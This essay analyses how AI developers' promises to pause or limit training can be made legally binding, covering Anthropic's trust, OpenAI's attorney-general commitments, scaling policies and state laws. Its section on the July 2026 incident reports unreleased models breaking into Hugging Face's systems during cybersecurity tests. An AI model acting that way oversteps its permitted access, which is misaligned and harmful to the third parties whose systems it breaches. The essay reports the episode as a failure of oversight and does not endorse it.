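The exact terms are now public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to the S-1. Anyone copying the design should start with those exhibits and check what vote is needed to change the trust, who can enforce it and what the company must tell the trustees.

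None of this is a limit on AGI. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. The law would protect a director who voted to stop, but that director would be voting against the strategy the company had just presented to the public.

### Whether the trust could stop a training run

Anthropic's trustees have the formal power to stop a training run. Suppose they learn that the company is about to train a model they consider too dangerous, and the chief executive wants to go ahead. They ask their four directors to stop it. If two refuse, the trustees can replace them, and the board can then vote four to three to cancel the run.

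To enforce the limit, the trustees first have to learn of a breach. loops describes advance notices for transfers of models or shares, but does not list the start of a large training run among the examples. The trustees also have to understand what they are told. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* includes AI safety among their fields of expertise, but Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The four trustees serving in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees, left in 2024.

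The directors are better placed, since two of them sit on the board's safety and risk committee. But it isn't clear that they would hear about a dangerous model in time. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board on a release. The board can overrule the chief executive on anything it knows about, but without such a rule he doesn't have to ask it before releasing a model.

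If the board did cancel the run, the effect would depend on the staff. Rijo reports that Anthropic's employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor, but those shares carry only votes, so losing them is a small penalty for someone with a better-paid offer. California law would also prevent Anthropic from enforcing a non-compete agreement. But staff who agreed with the board would greatly help enforce its decision, because managers can't secretly restart a run without engineers.

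Investors and suppliers can put pressure on a company without votes, so Amazon and Google have more power over Anthropic than their mostly non-voting shares give them. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at about $800 billion. If Anthropic paused development for long, it could lose funding while still owing money for computing.

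The stock offering reduced this pressure, at least for a while. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. If the company pauses, investors can sell their shares, but they can't take that money back. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. Even if a pause ended all revenue, $117 billion would replace it for about 21 months. A pause in training alone would cost much less, since customers could still use the existing models.

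Supporters of the trust can also argue that it can influence the company without a confrontation. Directors who know that the trustees can remove them have a reason to ask about safety early, and a chief executive who expects those questions may drop a risky plan before anyone votes on it. Outsiders wouldn't see this, so the lack of a public clash isn't evidence either way about whether the trust works.

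Frazier called Anthropic's arrangements "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, which may have preserved the mission or made the trust less independent. A fixed prohibition depends less on character, but unlike trustees, it can't adapt when a compute threshold goes out of date or a new danger appears.

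### A stronger charter provision

A drafter can combine the two approaches by giving a disinterested body a veto over one clearly defined act. The provision might read: "The company and its affiliates shall not begin a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP without the written consent of the holder of the Class S share." Section 141(a) allows the charter to move that decision away from the board. Any change to the provision, whether by amendment, merger or otherwise, should also require the Class S holder's consent.

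The Class S holder could block a training run just by withholding consent, while Anthropic's trust would have to replace directors to overrule the board. If the company went ahead without consent, it would breach its charter, and the holder could ask the Court of Chancery to stop the run without proving that the directors had failed to balance competing interests properly.

The provision should also require the company to give the holder 60 days' notice of each large run, along with access to test results and to the engineers. The company would pay the holder's costs in advance, including technical staff, so that managers couldn't cut off the holder's funding during a dispute. The company's contracts with investors and suppliers would suspend revenue targets, and ideally some payments, while a refusal was in force. Employees would keep their pay and shares.

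Investors might pay less for a company that somebody else can stop. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said they might discount Anthropic's stock merely because the company was a PBC. The shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading, above the offer price, so any discount can't have been ruinous. But Anthropic's buyers accepted a trust that chooses directors, and a veto over training would be a much bigger concession. A founder who wants such a veto should put it in the charter before the company depends on outside money, because every later investor will then buy shares on those terms.

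## Promises to a public authority: OpenAI and the attorneys general

On paper, a committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit company can hold back the company's models. The committee kept its powers when OpenAI restructured in October 2025 because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted. They could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, and OpenAI gave them a list of promises in return for not objecting. Because OpenAI made these promises to public officials, it can't end them in a deal with a business partner, as Microsoft did with its ban on developing AGI.

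### Why the attorneys general had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. According to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, it pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its mission. A charity has no owners who could sue if its directors misused its assets, so American states give their attorneys general that role. California's statute on charities also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, which gave its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, authority over OpenAI. Delaware's Attorney General represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

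This authority covers charitable property rather than dangerous technology, so Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, could bargain over AI safety only because it was part of a charity's mission. Neither official could have used the same power to demand promises from Microsoft or Anthropic, which have never been charities.

Jennings opened her review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert its nonprofit into a for-profit company. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Under pressure from Jennings and Bonta, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on 28 October 2025, and Bonta announced his agreement the same day. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General's Office listed what Bonta thought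 he had secured: proper use of charitable assets, priority for safety, and a commitment to stay in California.

### OpenAI's structure since the restructuring

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. The Foundation started with about 26 per cent of the PBC, worth roughly $130 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, calculates that a funding round in March 2026 could have cut that stake to about 22 per cent while raising its value to around $190 billion.

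Neither percentage would be enough to elect a board. The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors. It can also remove them, but clause 2 of the California Attorney General's memorandum doesn't describe that power as "sole", so other stockholders might be able to remove directors too. Clause 7 requires the Foundation's written approval before the PBC changes its mission, sells the company or, with some exceptions, creates new shares that vote on directors.

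All this lasts only as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and clause 2 lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up. Bonta has no veto, but clause 19 requires the Foundation to give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. Giving up the shares would almost certainly count as a change of control.

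The 21-day notice period doesn't start until the notice is complete, and Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. But if he objected, he would have to persuade OpenAI to drop the proposal or ask a court to block it. OpenAI also doesn't have to notify him of anything it does with its models, so it can start its largest ever training run without telling him.

A stock market listing could be the first serious test of these terms. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). If new investors wanted shares with the right to vote on directors, the Foundation would have to approve those shares, and it would have to notify Bonta if they weakened its own rights.

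### How far the promises reach into development

A PBC's directors normally have to balance stockholders' finances with the company's mission and other interests. Clause 8 required OpenAI to write into its PBC's charter that, on safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission. If a pause would cost $5 billion in revenue, OpenAI's directors could not directly count that loss against pausing, although an ordinary PBC's directors could. They could still argue that losing the money would make it harder to carry out the mission, and a court would struggle to distinguish that argument from a concern about profit.

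The mission doesn't require the directors to stop development either. It is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director might sincerely believe that humanity will be better off if OpenAI builds AGI before a careless rival does. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, although the official wording doesn't require OpenAI to build it.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024, released in November 2025, omitted the word "safely" from the mission, although every earlier filing had included it. This probably doesn't change the directors' duties, because clause 3 ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not its tax forms. Delaware's announcement also describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI.

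The memorandum doesn't fully define "safety and security issues". In November 2025, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the phrase includes all actions and decisions by members of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can therefore probably bring a training run under clause 8 by acting or deciding on it. But if nobody tells the committee about the run, the PBC's managers can treat it as an ordinary business decision.

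Clause 9 gives the committee its best claim to control development. The clause required the Foundation and the PBC to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, and to send that contract to Bonta. Since the committee oversees "model development", the right might cover starting a training run, but it has to be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring. If the committee reviewed finished models but not planned training runs at that time, OpenAI could argue that the right doesn't cover training runs. The contract or the September 2024 resolution that sets out the committee's powers might settle the question, but OpenAI had published neither by September 2026.

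Clause 11 is clearer but narrower. It lets the committee require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Cancelling a training run is arguably a stronger measure than halting a release, so the clause may not cover it. But the committee might achieve almost the same result with a milder demand, such as a more secure test environment before training continues. Bonta's lawyers could have avoided this ambiguity by adding "or the start or continuation of any training run" to the clause.

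Suppose the committee learns that the PBC is about to start a training run that the committee considers dangerous, and the PBC's managers refuse to wait. The committee can withhold its approval. If the managers reply that training doesn't need approval, the Foundation can sue the PBC, its subsidiary, under the contract or replace the PBC's directors. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would be suing a company they run or removing themselves.

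### Who signed, and what a breach would cost

Several clauses of the memorandum describe what "the PBC will" do, but only the nonprofit and the Attorney General are parties to it. If the PBC broke one of these commitments, the Attorney General's claim under the memorandum would be against the nonprofit, which would then have to use its control over the PBC to correct the problem. A lawyer employed by OpenAI's operating company signed on the nonprofit's behalf, which suggests that the two may not have been negotiating at arm's length. A drafter should have both entities sign.

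The memorandum also sets no penalty for a breach. Bonta could ask the San Francisco court that handles disputes to order OpenAI to comply. Compensation would make little sense, because a secretive or careless training run wouldn't cost the state a measurable sum.

Bonta could also argue that he is no longer bound by his promise not to object, since clause 22 made it conditional on the information OpenAI gave him. That threat would have been powerful before the restructuring, but The Fletcher School notes that SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months afterwards, and OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026. A judge would be very reluctant to undo a transaction that so many investors had relied on. An attorney general has the most power before consenting, so penalties need to be in the document from the start.

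An attorney general is a better holder of OpenAI's promises than a business partner, but OpenAI still has bargaining power over him. According to the memorandum's opening paragraphs, the company accounts for thousands of jobs in California and over $1 billion a year in economic benefits to the state. To get weaker terms, OpenAI could promise more jobs or threaten to leave. The two sides can agree to end the memorandum without consulting the public, and a future attorney general might care more about the jobs.

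### Delaware's statement and the OpenAI Charter

Jennings obtained nearly the same commitments. Not For Private Gain matches California's clauses to paragraphs of the Delaware statement and shows that both include the approval right, the power to halt releases and the 21 days' notice. The notice duties differ mainly in that only California is entitled to advance notice of a move of headquarters. Jennings has an advantage because the Foundation and the PBC are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines their directors' duties.

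California and Delaware treat the OpenAI Charter differently. California's clause 4 requires the PBC to publish the Charter but only describes its principles as ones the PBC "will use", whereas Delaware's announcement lists "using the principles" among the commitments. Not For Private Gain describes the agreements as requiring the PBC to "adopt" the Charter, which is stronger than California's wording.

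This affects the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI. If OpenAI left the Charter on its website but ignored that promise, Bonta would have to argue that a description of the Charter also created a duty to follow it. Jennings would have a somewhat easier case if her statement uses the same words as her announcement.

### What the safety committee has done

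Zico Kolter chairs the committee. He sits only on the Foundation's board, but clause 10 lets him attend the PBC's board meetings and receive the information its directors get. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

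Kolter was under oath, so his testimony is better evidence than a company announcement. It shows that the committee does more than receive reports. But he described requests, and his testimony does not establish whether the PBC could have refused them. Not For Private Gain notes that the dates of the requests and the reasons for them are not public. His remarks about final reviews also suggest that the committee usually acts once a model exists, not before training begins.

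The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. It could fix this lack of staff itself, because Clause 13 obliges the PBC to provide the staff and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

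At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave one possible reason for the lack of staff. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That fairly describes where the researchers work, but it leaves out the committee's duty to supervise them.

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance clause by clause in September 2026:

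| California clause | OpenAI's commitment | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | PBC directors consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant | Safety incidents during the year |
| 9 | The committee has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | No sign of a breach, but the contract is secret |
| 11 | The committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
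| 13 | The PBC gives the Foundation staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No known staff for oversight |
| 15 | Most PBC directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Most have business ties to OpenAI or its market |
| 19 | 21 days' notice of key changes | Presumed compliant | No known event that required notice |

The coalition wanted a stricter deal, so it had some reason to judge OpenAI harshly, but it gave OpenAI credit where it found evidence of compliance. Several of its doubts come from secrecy that OpenAI could end by publishing the contracts. Clause 15 lets the PBC's board judge whether its own members are independent. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards in July. Both of their companies are OpenAI customers.

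### The July 2026 incident as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it had not released had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The incident therefore tested the committee's oversight of development, not its power to halt a release.

OpenAI's staff had chances to stop the cybersecurity tests. On 27 June they connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that ending them "was not required". The company resumed testing on 7 July after repairing a crashed server. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to report such incidents to Bonta. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet his office each quarter, so a problem could begin and end between two meetings.

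Not For Private Gain cites the incident as a reason to doubt that OpenAI complies with clause 8. The incident is good evidence of poor supervision, but clause 8 governs what directors may consider, not how well their decisions turn out. To prove a breach, an attorney general would need something like board minutes or emails showing that directors had put revenue or a launch date ahead of safety. If the directors never discussed the tests, the attorney general could make a separate claim that they had neglected their duty.

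OpenAI called the incident a potential "warning shot" and said the committee would oversee its investigation. In August, OpenAI paused some training and testing of its Astra models until they met stricter security requirements. It is unclear whether the committee was involved in that decision. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These assessors could give the committee information it lacked in June, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to keep using them.

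### Two duties due in autumn 2026

Clause 14 gave OpenAI a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, took the role on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline. The clause refers to a "current" director, so, read very strictly, it might have required OpenAI to move an existing director off the PBC's board. Delaware's version requires only that two directors serve solely on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI now has them.

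*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum because nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. If Christiano and Kolter wanted the Foundation to replace a PBC director, they would need four of those nine to reach a majority. They are closer to a majority on the safety committee, which Christiano also joined. OpenAI had named four members by the time of the restructuring. If all four have stayed, Christiano is the fifth, and he and Kolter need one more vote.

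Christiano will probably be outspoken on the board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and listed slowing development "as necessary" among the steps a company could take by itself. He also asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

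The PBC's first annual report on its progress towards the mission would help them do so, but it does not appear to have been published by early December. Clause 17 requires "fully public reports at least annually", which most naturally means the first was due by late October, a year after the restructuring. OpenAI could argue that the clause sets no date, so a report before the end of the year would be soon enough. The clause also doesn't say what the report must cover, beyond progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain wants it to explain what OpenAI counts as a safety decision, how the committee has used its powers and whether those powers would survive a stock market listing. A drafter who wants those answers should list the questions in the agreement and set a date.

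### California's lawsuit

After the Hugging Face incident, Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice has also served one. These inquiries are separate from the investigation into user safety, data practices and child protection that 42 state attorneys general had begun by June.

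In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. His office announced the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state still has to prove these allegations. They concern how OpenAI built and tested its models, the part of its work that the memorandum covers least clearly.

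On its title page, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's law on unfair business practices and a provision on public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms or endangers the community. Neither law depends on the October 2025 promises or on OpenAI's charitable origins, so Bonta could bring similar claims against a developer that had never been a nonprofit. He was free to use these laws because the memorandum reserves his other rights.

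The lawsuit also avoids two weaknesses in the memorandum. It seeks civil penalties, which the memorandum doesn't provide for, and it names the PBC as a defendant alongside the Foundation. If Bonta wins an injunction against both, the court could order the PBC, which trains the models, to change how it trains them, without waiting for the Foundation to act.

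## Published promises to stop, and the laws that can make them binding

Two public officials can go to court over OpenAI's commitments to California and Delaware. Most promises to slow or stop AI development give no one that power, because the company only published them and can later change them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* nevertheless calls voluntary commitments "the actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable AI systems. Lawmakers have begun to give some of these promises legal force, while companies have been rewriting them.

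### Why a published policy is seldom a contract

A contract needs an offer that somebody accepts and, usually, something given in return. A safety policy on a website usually has neither, since it describes the company's plans and requires nothing from the reader. In 2004, passengers sued Northwest Airlines for giving their booking records to NASA despite the privacy policy on its website. A federal court in Minnesota held that the policy was not a contract, and noted that the passengers did not claim to have read it.

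A company's public promise can be binding if the company asks people to do something in return. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball* (1893), a company had advertised £100 to anyone who used its remedy as directed and still caught influenza. It said it had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was sincere. Mrs Carlill used the remedy, caught influenza and won her £100 in the English Court of Appeal. An AI company could copy this by offering a large sum to anyone who proves that it trained a model past a stated limit, but the companies that promised to stop have made no such offer.

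Employees who joined a company because of its safety policy might have a better claim than the public. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay on Anthropic, mentions a critic who heard from employees more than a dozen times that the company's policy "binds them to a mast". But California law lets employers change such policies in some circumstances. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company withdrew a promise of job security it had made to its managers. The state's supreme court held that an employer can end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and doesn't take away benefits employees have already earned.

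A company can therefore normally rewrite its own safety policy unless it has put the policy's promises into a contract or charter, or a statute forbids the change.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, each matching a degree of danger with the safeguards it required. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". "Scaling" meant any broad increase in capability, whether from more compute or better methods, so the commitment limited development as well as release.

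The original text of Anthropic's policy says "We commit to pause training" if a model's capabilities are about to outrun the security measures around it, so *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* is wrong to describe the pause as implicit in the policy and "promised nowhere". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

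| Version | What Anthropic promised | When it could do less |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause if its safeguards fell behind | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | Not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | If a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards |
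| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay only in certain competitive situations | Whenever Anthropic judges that those situations do not apply |

GovAI traces the exceptions, which mattered more with each version. Anthropic still opened its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) by calling it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without safeguards. But a footnote released the company if a competitor was careless enough, so in practice the promise depended on what the least careful competitor did.

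Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the general promise. It separates the company's plans from recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy retained two promises to delay development, one for when Anthropic has a clear lead and one for when its rivals have strong safeguards. Anthropic decides whether either condition is met.

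In its announcement, Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a danger threshold, but its tests often left the answer unclear. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the old policy's safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the RAND Corporation considered security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued, as it did again in June, that if one developer paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead.

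GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause. GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first but came to prefer it on balance. They reasoned that Anthropic was unlikely to pause alone anyway, and that an honest statement is better than a promise it would not keep. In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

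But GovAI also thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have angered the public and perhaps drawn in regulators, whereas a risk report that admits a danger and justifies going ahead probably won't do either. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that outsiders had already lost confidence in the promise. It cites a prediction market whose estimate of the chance that Anthropic would ever pause fell from about a third to about 2 per cent.

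The harshest criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, announced in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The organisers' main charges include the loss of the unilateral pause commitments, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The signatories include the Harvard law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, as well as people who want AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

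The February change did weaken Anthropic's promise, but "quietly" is unfair, because the company announced the change in a long post that gave its reasons. Amodei had answered a similar criticism in October, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the change among the company's failings. According to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he replied that the company needed the flexibility and had made other costly choices for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering dangerous biology. Those choices are evidence of good intentions, but a promise to pause is useful when outsiders can't be sure of a company's intentions.

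The process for changing the policy is also entirely internal. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that version 3.2 later gave the trust power to demand outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. That improves oversight, but the trust still cannot veto changes to the policy. Anthropic put version 3.4 into effect on 8 July.

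### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI has not changed the stop-and-assist promise in its Charter since 2018. The promise applies only if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain confirmed in September 2026 that the promise was still on OpenAI's website, but found little sign of how OpenAI now regards it.

All the conditions are matters of opinion, and OpenAI decides whether they are met. It could say that no rival shares its values, or that a rival is not careful enough. To argue this about Anthropic, the most obvious candidate, it could now quote *The MisAnthropic Statement*. As long as OpenAI expects to have its own AGI by the end of 2026, it can also deny that anyone else will get there first.

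If OpenAI wanted to keep the promise, it would need to decide what "assisting" means. It might lend the other project its chips, share its research or send its staff, and each would affect investors who paid for OpenAI to compete. The two companies would also need careful antitrust advice, because they would be leading developers agreeing that one of them will stop competing. A more useful version of the promise would name an outside panel to decide whether a rival qualifies, and would list what OpenAI must hand over.

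### OpenAI's promise to halt at critical capability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is closer to a usable limit. The April 2025 version sets High and Critical thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level. OpenAI writes that specification itself, so it controls when the halt ends.

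In May 2026 the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain compares the two:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches Critical capability | OpenAI stops further development | No equivalent rule |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
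| Who judges thresholds and safeguards | An internal Safety Advisory Group | No equivalent assignment |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely left out |

OpenAI soon had to apply the stronger document. On 18 August it announced a preliminary finding that its unreleased Astra model might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. It promised new safeguards and an updated Preparedness Framework, and said it would slow training in the meantime. It paused some training and testing, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August and launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

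This interruption was real, though partial and short, and a company that saw the framework as mere publicity would probably not have made it. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical before updating the framework to specify the safeguards a Critical model needs. The company listed safeguards, including isolated test environments and better protection for the model's weights, but it chose them during the emergency. Under the framework, it should have written the standard first and then checked the model against it.

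Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how detailed a safeguard must be to count as "specified". A holder with inspection rights could have asked for the test results and the date each safeguard was working, but the public had only OpenAI's announcements.

### How well companies keep such promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues examined whether 16 companies had kept the commitments they made in 2023. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats, and scored each company on all 30.

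The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 hardly develop models of their own, so the commitment did not fit them well.

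These scores measure only what companies had published by the end of 2024. Wang and her colleagues relied on the companies' own documents and gave a zero if they found no evidence. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero, while one that described its good intentions at length might score too high. The study also can't show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have acted anyway. None of the eight commitments required anyone to stop developing a model, which is far more expensive than publishing a safety evaluation, so a score of 83 per cent is weak evidence that a company would keep a promise to pause.

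Companies' promises about military work are a closer parallel, because keeping them meant turning down money. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's founder, Max Tegmark, as saying of the old bans, "Boy oh boy has that changed". Some of these changes may have been sensible, and Anthropic kept enough limits to end up in a court fight with the Pentagon. But the reversals suggest that companies drop published bans when keeping them means giving up too much money.

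### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and they must then comply with it.

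That last duty makes a published promise legally binding. If a company's framework says it will halt training at a certain capability and the company continues anyway, it has broken the law. But SB 53 doesn't require the framework to include a halt. A company can comply by describing a cautious review process that always ends in permission to continue.

A company can also lower its own standard, but if the change is material, it has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It could try to change its rule on Monday, start a run that the old rule forbade on Tuesday, and publish the change three weeks later. The state would argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes another. The statute would be clearer and stronger if a weaker rule took effect only some months after publication.

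Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. There were 92 days in the quarter, or 132,480 minutes, so:

$17,000,000,000 ÷ 132,480 ≈ $128,000 a minute

$1,000,000 ÷ $128,000 ≈ 8 minutes

The maximum fine for one violation is therefore about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The state might count several violations in a single forbidden run, but even 100 of them would cost the company only about 13 hours' revenue. Fines that small can't by themselves deter a company that expects to gain from breaking its promise, though the publicity and the legal process might.

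The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent complaint under SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability the model had not shown. Not For Private Gain cites the release as a reason to question OpenAI's compliance.

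Ambiguous wording helps the company in such a dispute, because the state has to prove the violation and the company wrote the text. SB 53 also excuses reasonable, good-faith statements about risk. As of early December, Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have sought a penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex. His November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws, although one of them, on unfair business practices, lets the state use breaches of other statutes as evidence of an unlawful practice.

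Three months after the complaint, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework. If that is now its framework under SB 53, the promise to halt development is no longer in the document that the state can most easily enforce. Bonta could argue that the Preparedness Framework still counts, since it is public and covers the same risks. He would have an easier case if OpenAI said it was following the Preparedness Framework when it wasn't, because SB 53 separately forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

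### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The New York Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million, or about 23 minutes of Anthropic's revenue, for later ones.

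The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever they had promised. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's SB 53. Both laws let a company revise its framework if it publishes and explains the change.

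### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act sets its own standard for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Their developers must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

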